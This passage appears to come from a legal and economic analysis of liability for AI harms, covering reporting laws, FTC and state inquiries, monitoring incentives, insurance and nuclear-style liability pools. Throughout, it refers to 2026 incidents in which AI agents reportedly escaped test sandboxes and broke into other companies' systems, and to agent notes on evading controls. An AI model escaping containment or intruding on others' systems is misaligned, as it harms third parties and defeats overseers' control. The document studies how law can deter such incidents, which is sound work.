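Governments face the same problem when the evidence is in another country. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ reasoned that Albania's exclusive control of its territory could make direct proof impossible for Britain, so it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court inferred from this that Albania knew about the mines.

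The inference still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The ICJ also declined to hold it against Britain that it withheld some of its naval orders for secrecy, so a state that hides evidence there risks less than a company does under the EU directive. A claim about AI raises a further difficulty because the developer, not its government, usually holds the logs. Australia could not prove from OpenAI's records what American officials knew about the Medicare intrusion.

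### Laws that require reports and audits

Reporting laws produce evidence before anyone sues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law, which covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

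The exclusion may be narrower than that. It is part of a category covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it applies to tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on practice machines, not an escape. Even if the exclusion does not apply, a regulator would have to show that the models used deception and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report.

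Reports under SB 53 go to the state, not to the public. California requires companies to tell people when hackers have taken their personal data, but KQED found no equivalent duty for a developer to tell the public when its AI system did the hacking. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures, though others may have had failures they did not disclose.

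New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline would not have exposed the July intrusions any sooner if New York defines an incident as narrowly as California does. It also would not shorten the weeks before a developer notices an intrusion.

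Audits could help with that. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could ask whether anyone reads the logs, or try to reach the internet from a supposedly closed test machine. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own written policy might miss a wrong belief that everyone in the company shares.

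*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, announced in October that all AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and remedy them. Whether companies can be penalised for ignoring this requirement depends on the statutes behind it.

### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

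Public authorities can demand evidence that a victim cannot. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These covered all earlier intrusions by its models, any staff concerns about safeguards, and notes in which AI agents reportedly explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely.

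The letter warned of sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or losing evidence that a party should have kept. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. After receiving such a letter, a company will find it much harder to claim that a routine deletion of old logs was innocent.

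OpenAI promised the officials a technical report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, and published one on 26 August. Two days earlier, Alabama's attorney general had announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi.

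The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its own inquiry in the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the inquiry also covered METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for developers. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

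The latest reported step came on 26 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, writes that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies. The FTC is still gathering evidence, which it does before deciding whether to sue.

The FTC's powers suit these incidents imperfectly. It acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of that kind. Documents that companies hand over in such an inquiry are also confidential by law, so Hugging Face could not simply ask to read them. The inquiry would affect q mainly through facts the FTC published in a complaint or settlement.

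### When looking for misconduct does not pay

By late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. They are also the two developers from which the FTC demanded documents in October. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose, since Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Anthropic could probably have stayed silent, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing.

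The law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed this problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A company that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongs has a reason to prevent them, but monitoring and internal investigations also produce evidence against it. If these measures raise the company's chance of being punished by more than they reduce misconduct, it saves money by not taking them.

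Suppose a developer's AI agents quietly break into ten companies a year and cause $2 million of harm to each (the figures are invented). Victims trace 20% of these intrusions to the developer. For $1 million a year, the developer could monitor its logs and stop four of the ten. The total cost to society would then fall from $20 million to $13 million ($12 million of harm plus $1 million for monitoring). If the developer reported the other six intrusions, it would pay for the harm from all six. If it kept them secret, staff might talk or a court might order disclosure, so the share traced to it would rise from 20% to 50%.

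| What the developer does | Yearly cost if damages are always $2 million | Yearly cost if damages are $10 million for unreported intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not review its logs | $4 million | $20 million |
| Reviews them but tells nobody | $7 million | $31 million |
| Reviews them and reports | $13 million | $13 million |

With ordinary damages, the developer does best by not reviewing its logs. Arlen and Kraakman propose making the sanction depend on the company's conduct. A company that monitors, reports what it finds and cooperates pays a reduced amount, and any other company pays much more. The reduced amount should not be zero, because the company would then have little reason to avoid risky activities. In the example, damages above $6.5 million for unreported intrusions are enough to make the developer review its logs and report.

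The law could instead keep damages for unreported intrusions at $2 million and give developers that report them a discount. But the discounted payment would have to be below $500,000, leaving victims with less than a quarter of their losses. It is therefore better to reduce fines and punitive damages and leave compensation alone.

Federal sentencing guidelines for convicted companies already work roughly this way. A company starts with five points, before other adjustments, which means the court multiplies a base fine by between one and two. If the company reported the crime promptly, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, it loses all five points and the multiplier falls to between 0.05 and 0.2. If it only cooperated and accepted responsibility, it loses two points and the multiplier is between 0.6 and 1.2. To get the full reduction, a company must report before disclosure or a government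 investigation is imminent. Anthropic's conduct fits that condition well, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public.

### Whether the remedy suits AI developers

Arlen and Kraakman had in mind human employees, whom monitoring deters partly because they fear being caught. An AI agent has no such fear, but monitoring still helps because the developer can interrupt the agent and retrain the model. Monitoring AI agents is also far easier. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in a few days, whereas an employer cannot replay everything its staff did. A court or regulator could therefore reasonably expect a developer to read its logs, and treat a developer that did not as having failed to monitor.

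It is harder to check whether a developer has reported everything, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the models did to its servers, but only OpenAI's contained the models' reasoning and the earlier warnings. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May incidents, the 27 June alert and the discovery on 5 July, which matter most for deciding whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI described those events itself, but outsiders could not confirm from this review that its description was complete.

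Developers should therefore receive a reduced sanction only if they let outsiders choose which logs to examine. The FTC's interest in METR could make that harder. If a regulator can obtain an evaluator's notes, a developer has a reason to give the evaluator less access, just as a company has a reason to avoid investigating itself. Regulators could avoid this by counting wide access as cooperation and penalising developers that restrict it.

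### Written records and tested safeguards

Developers can also create evidence in advance by documenting their decisions to reduce safeguards, as Cohen and colleagues advise. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation improves safety and reduces liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

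The July cases suggest that a record improves safety only if somebody has to test what it states. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, which was wrong. Before the tests, it could have written a careful risk assessment that listed the same supposed lack of access as a safeguard. That document would have supported Anthropic's defence by showing that it had considered containment, but the machines would still have been online. Anthropic says that validating the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs could have helped.

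A record of the 27 June decision might have done more. If OpenAI's on-call staff had needed to write down why the test could safely continue and get a senior colleague's agreement, the leaders who missed the message board might have learned about it before the break-in. If those leaders had then let the test continue, the record would have been strong evidence against OpenAI. A company that wants only to defend itself will avoid writing such records, so regulators would have to require them.

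Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* recommends that companies, besides keeping records, test whether they can shut down an AI agent quickly and whether their logs allow them to reconstruct what it did. It also recommends rehearsing an incident in which they do not at first know that the activity came from their own systems. OpenAI was in that position from 11 to 20 July, and a signed risk assessment would not have helped it identify the source sooner.

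## Harms larger than a company can pay

A victim who traces the harm to a developer and wins in court may still collect very little, because no judgment can make a company pay more than it has. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used its service. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, it had debts of more than $50 million. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

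The lawsuits do not seem to have caused the bankruptcy. The company blamed high development costs, and it and Google had agreed in January to settle with several families. But anyone with an unpaid claim now has to share what is left with the other creditors after secured lenders are paid. Much of the company's value had already gone. In August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit over a death, Google hired the founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology, most of which went to shareholders. The families also sued Google, which could certainly pay.

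### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes from its assets and insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Such people take too little care and do too many dangerous things. Shavell imagines an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it has only $100 million to lose.

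People and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. In the running example, spending $50 million a year on care cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. A developer with $4 billion that takes no care and buys no insurance expects to lose $40 million a year. Taking care and insuring fully would cost it $70 million a year, with $50 million going on care and $20 million on a fair premium, so it does neither.

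Whether leading developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It would have to pay a $10 billion judgment from its reserves or from new investors, who might not want its shares after such an accident. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024 and could pay the same judgment from about five weeks' earnings. BP has paid about $65 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and survived by selling assets.

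American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, an engineered disease that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm, which no company could pay. If a model created a 0.01% yearly chance of such a disease, the expected harm would be $1.3 billion a year. A developer with $500 billion would expect to lose only $50 million a year, because it could not lose more than it had.

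### Subsidiaries and small contractors

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. This encourages people to invest in companies they cannot supervise, but it also protects a parent company that owns all the shares of a subsidiary. If a parent worth $100 billion moves its model testing into a subsidiary with $1 billion, taking care saves the group $8 million a year instead of $80 million.

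American courts make an exception, known as piercing the corporate veil, when owners abuse the company form, for example to commit fraud. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that under *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a parent company is liable for the cleanup costs of a toxic site only if a court can pierce the veil or if the parent itself ran the operations that caused the pollution. By that reasoning, a parent whose own engineers train a model could not avoid liability by selling it through a subsidiary, but a parent that only appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves its budget probably would not be liable.

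*Bestfoods* also gave economists a way to measure how limited liability affects safety. Before 1998, federal courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or merely could have controlled it, while courts elsewhere already used a narrow test. The ruling therefore gave new protection to parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, looking at plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. The data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

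In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts. The study covers routine pollution, not rare disasters, but managers who spend less on preventing a visible and fairly common hazard are unlikely to be more careful about one they have never seen.

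The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports weaker evidence in the same direction. Each additional layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, though groups may add layers because their work pollutes more.

A company can also pass dangerous work to an independent firm. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Pesticide dust covered the plant's floor, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The authorities fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32, and it never paid. A court did fine Allied $13.2 million for its own discharges into the river that Life Sciences also polluted.

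In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this pattern across the American economy. They studied diseases that appear many years after workers are exposed to a hazard, which gives a small firm time to close before anyone sues. Their regressions of the number of small firms entering each industry between 1967 and 1980 suggested that liability had encouraged large companies to shed hazardous tasks. However, small firms can multiply for other reasons, and the later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* was more cautious. It found that strict liability reduced spills overall and that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number.

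A frontier developer cannot easily hand training to a tiny contractor, because training needs huge amounts of computing power. Running AI agents needs much less, so a large company that wanted an agent to do something dangerous could hire a start-up with a rented server and few assets.

### What happened when Texas required cover

Thousands of small oil and gas producers in Texas could avoid responsibility for a leaking well by going bankrupt. To remedy this, a 2001 state law required every producer to post a bond or other financial security, which most bought from private firms. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the regulator had assigned. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these staggered deadlines to separate the law's effect from changes in the oil price.

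| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in a year | Up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Wells that departing producers abandoned, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that most of the producers that left the industry were small. In the year the Texas rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Insurers charged more to producers with bad safety records, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. Larger firms with better records took over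 most of the production. The blowout figures are the least certain because they compare the whole state before and after the law passed, but Texas's other rule changes in those years were mostly procedural.

The requirement did not keep up with plugging costs. The law let a producer with 11 to 99 wells post $50,000 for all of them. By 2026 plugging a single abandoned well cost the state $55,629 on average, up from $23,807 ten years earlier, according to IEEFA, a research group on energy finance. Inside Climate News reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells. Owners have also avoided their obligations by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, shows that wells with low revenue tend to pass to firms with low revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing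 model to a company with no assets to pay damages.

### Insurance, reserves and other people's money

Shavell's article goes through several remedies, and their effects on the developer with $4 billion differ greatly.

| Rule | Care saves the developer each year |
|---|---|
| No special rule | $32 million |
| Compulsory $10 billion cover, and the insurer can check care | $80 million |
| Compulsory $10 billion cover, and the insurer cannot check care | Nothing |
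| Minimum assets of $7 billion | $56 million |
| Liability of a parent that can pay in full | $80 million |

Compulsory insurance works well only if the premium depends on how much care the developer takes. An insurer that can check for the safety programme charges a developer $20 million if it has the programme and $100 million if it does not. An insurer that cannot check charges every developer the same. A fully insured developer then has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which risks its own $4 billion. In Shavell's account, insurers can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its staff. An insurer could likewise confirm that a test machine has no route to the internet, but would find it harder to judge whether the people on duty would recognise a warning.

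Insurers are not offering cover on this scale. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard forms to exclude generative AI claims from businesses' general liability policies. Specialist policies cover smaller losses, such as those caused by a chatbot's errors. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the damage from the accident in the example.

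A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would amount to a ban. Pollution insurance became scarce after Congress made companies liable for toxic sites in 1980. At least a dozen American insurers were selling it by 1983, but *Environmental risk management through insurance* describes how the market collapsed by the end of 1984, when the London firms that insured the insurers withdrew. About eight insurers remained worldwide, most covering small sites such as petrol stations. For AI, a requirement of perhaps $500 million would be more realistic. It would add little to the money available after a $10 billion accident, so its main benefit would be having an outsider inspect the company's safeguards.

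A minimum asset requirement avoids the need for an insurer, but it excludes companies that could pay for the risk they create. A careful developer in the example causes $20 million of expected harm a year. It might be willing to pay that amount but unable to show $7 billion in assets. If the law required a $7 billion cash deposit, and the developer could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, the deposit would cost it $700 million a year. Shavell (2005) discusses the same trade-off in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Both requirements can improve safety, but they can also keep out some firms whose activity is worth having.

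Making parent companies liable is the most direct way to deal with thinly funded subsidiaries, if the parent can influence what the subsidiary does. The case for making lenders liable is less clear. A bank that might have to pay for accidents could insist on safety checks before it lends. But the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that lender liability can reduce care. The bank raises its interest rate to cover the risk, which leaves the borrower with less money in years without an accident, and so with less to lose if one happens.

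### Paying for a catastrophe through smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should impose damages before a catastrophe, because afterward the developer may be bankrupt or the courts themselves destroyed. He proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done far worse, courts add punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness.

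In the example, $6 billion of the accident's $10 billion in harm goes unpaid because the developer has only $4 billion. Without care, the expected value of the unpaid harm is $60 million a year. Suppose the same weak containment also leads to smaller escapes, each doing $20 million of harm, with a yearly chance of 10% without care and 2% with it. After a smaller escape, the court would order $20 million in compensation and $600 million in punitive damages, because a 10% chance of paying $600 million has an expected value of $60 million a year, which equals the expected unpaid harm.

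| Expected payment each year | Without care | With care | Care saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the $10 billion accident, limited to $4 billion | $40 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| Compensation for smaller escapes | $2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Punitive damages for smaller escapes | $60 million | $12 million | $48 million |
| Total | $102 million | $20.4 million | $81.6 million |

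The developer now spends the $50 million. It can also easily afford the punitive award, which is why the method works when a larger judgment after the catastrophe would not.

But the court has to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. An estimate of 0.1% a year gives a punitive award of $60 million, while an estimate of 5% gives $3 billion. The example also assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. If a $5 million filter halved the smaller escapes but left the large accident just as likely, the developer would still save $31 million a year by buying it. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on the kinds of harm whose prevention also reduces the larger risk.

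The American Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and here they are 30 times the compensation. Courts may consider harm that could have happened but did not. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court limited this to harm the claimant might have suffered, which excludes the millions of others Weil has in mind. A legislature could instead create a civil penalty, payable to the state, for exposing the public to such a risk. That would also cover cases like the July intrusion, where Hugging Face chose not to sue.

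A $600 million penalty would also give developers a strong reason to conceal escapes. Offering a discount for reporting would reduce the penalty meant to make up for the missing $6 billion, so the law should instead set a much higher penalty for concealed escapes.

### A model law on catastrophic harm

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. To establish strict liability on this basis, an American claimant would have to persuade a judge that training a frontier model is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care.

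The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, wants state legislatures to declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, published in July 2026, applies to four kinds of harm: at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness of at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Except for infrastructure disruption, the harm can come from one event or build up over 12 months.

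The bill makes only frontier developers liable. It defines them as companies that have carried out a training run above a set amount of computing power (10²⁶ operations is the suggested figure) and that control a sufficiently capable general model. Developers that contributed to the same model are jointly and severally liable. Deployers, hosting companies and users are exempt from the new liability but not from existing law. A developer cannot argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Victims can sue individually or as a group, within six years of discovering the injury, and a state's attorney general can seek court orders and penalties. Penalties are capped at $5 million per violation, except where the harm is to critical infrastructure.

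Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for the bill: reasonable care cannot remove the danger, and victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a laboratory. Both are good reasons for strict liability, but strict liability does not help if the developer cannot pay. The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets. The developer with $4 billion would be certain to lose in court, but it would still save only $32 million by taking care, so it would not spend the $50 million to do so.

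The bill could make insurance harder to get. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. The aim is to stop developers from passing their liability to customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify. Courts would probably interpret the clause according to its aim, and legislators could remove the doubt by exempting insurers. The bill also excludes lenders and passive investors, and it covers a parent company only if the parent has day-to-day authority over the model's development. This gives parents a reason to leave safety decisions to their subsidiaries, as *Bestfoods* does.

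Developers also have fair objections. If a terrorist uses a model to attack a power grid, the developer pays even if it did everything possible to prevent it. Oddly, the bill's separate clause on published model weights covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years, while the main rule has neither limit. Strict liability also burdens most the companies that can pay. If it raises Google's costs but not those of a competitor with few assets, some dangerous work may move to the competitor, as hazardous production may have done after 1967.

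### Bills that would protect developers

Other bills would instead protect developers from lawsuits if they meet certain standards. California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, giving certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025 but not passed, applies when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI for their clients. It would protect a developer from claims over the model's errors if the developer had published documents describing the model's abilities and limits and had not been reckless.

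Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, is the closest opposite of the Future of Life Institute's bill. It used similar thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, but above them it would have protected a frontier developer from liability if the developer had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which requires audits.

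Supporters argue that developers will invest in safety if they know in advance what the law expects. As with the immunity schemes Haykel describes, this can work when protection depends on running the $50 million programme. But if publishing reports is enough, the developer can get the same protection for the price of writing them, and liability gives it no reason to pay for the programme.

### How nuclear power combines private and public money

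American manufacturers and electricity companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from ruinous claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today a reactor's operator must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays into a shared pool, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide a little over $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, which could include public money.

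The international nuclear liability conventions, beginning with Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, make the operator alone liable, without proof of fault. This avoids long disputes over how much each party contributed to the harm, and it spares suppliers lawsuits like those against DuPont. American law reaches nearly the same result by having one fund pay on behalf of whoever is liable. In countries that have joined the updated Paris system, the operator must have cover for at least €700 million. The state where the reactor stands contributes up to €500 million more, and all the member states together contribute another €300 million.

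Only one American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, has seriously tested the system. Insurers paid about $71 million, so the operators never had to use the pool. Removing a cap on liability does not help victims once the company has run out of money. Japan has no cap, but after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 its government had to finance most of the compensation, which has passed ¥10 trillion, because the operator, Tepco, could not.

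### Whether a cap would weaken care in AI

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), opponents of nuclear power argued that the American cap on liability encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court disagreed, because regulators still had to license each reactor and an accident would hurt its owner more than almost anyone. Three Mile Island supported the second reason, since cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid to outsiders. AI developers lack this incentive to be careful, since an AI agent that destroys other people's systems may leave its developer's own data centre and model intact.

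Suppose that six AI developers copied the American arrangement. Each buys $500 million of insurance and pays up to $1.5 billion into a pool after an accident at any of the six, with no further liability. Victims of the $10 billion accident would receive $9.5 billion, instead of the $4 billion that one developer could pay. But taking care would save the developer only $12 million in payments to the pool and at most $4 million in premiums, which is at most half of what it would save without the scheme.

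The other five developers would together save $60 million a year if the first one took care, so they would have good reason to insist that it did. Nuclear operators do something similar through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect members' plants, and the industry's insurer takes the results into account. AI developers might be less willing to let rivals inspect their work, because they compete much more directly than electricity companies in different regions. The pool could avoid this problem by hiring an independent inspector. The pool could also make the developer that caused the accident pay first, up to everything it owns, and use the others' money only for the rest.

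Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends a version of the nuclear model for AI. Frontier developers alone would be liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit and whether or not they were at fault, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, monitor their customers and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. This would be particularly useful for AI because insurers have no record of past disasters from which to calculate premiums.

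As with space launches, the comparison with nuclear power is weakest where a developer has lost control of its model, because a reactor stays in one place under one licensed operator. A pool of American developers would also collect nothing from a foreign company whose AI agent did the damage. And a nuclear accident happens at one plant, while a flaw shared by every copy of a model could cause accidents in many places at once and quickly exhaust the pool.
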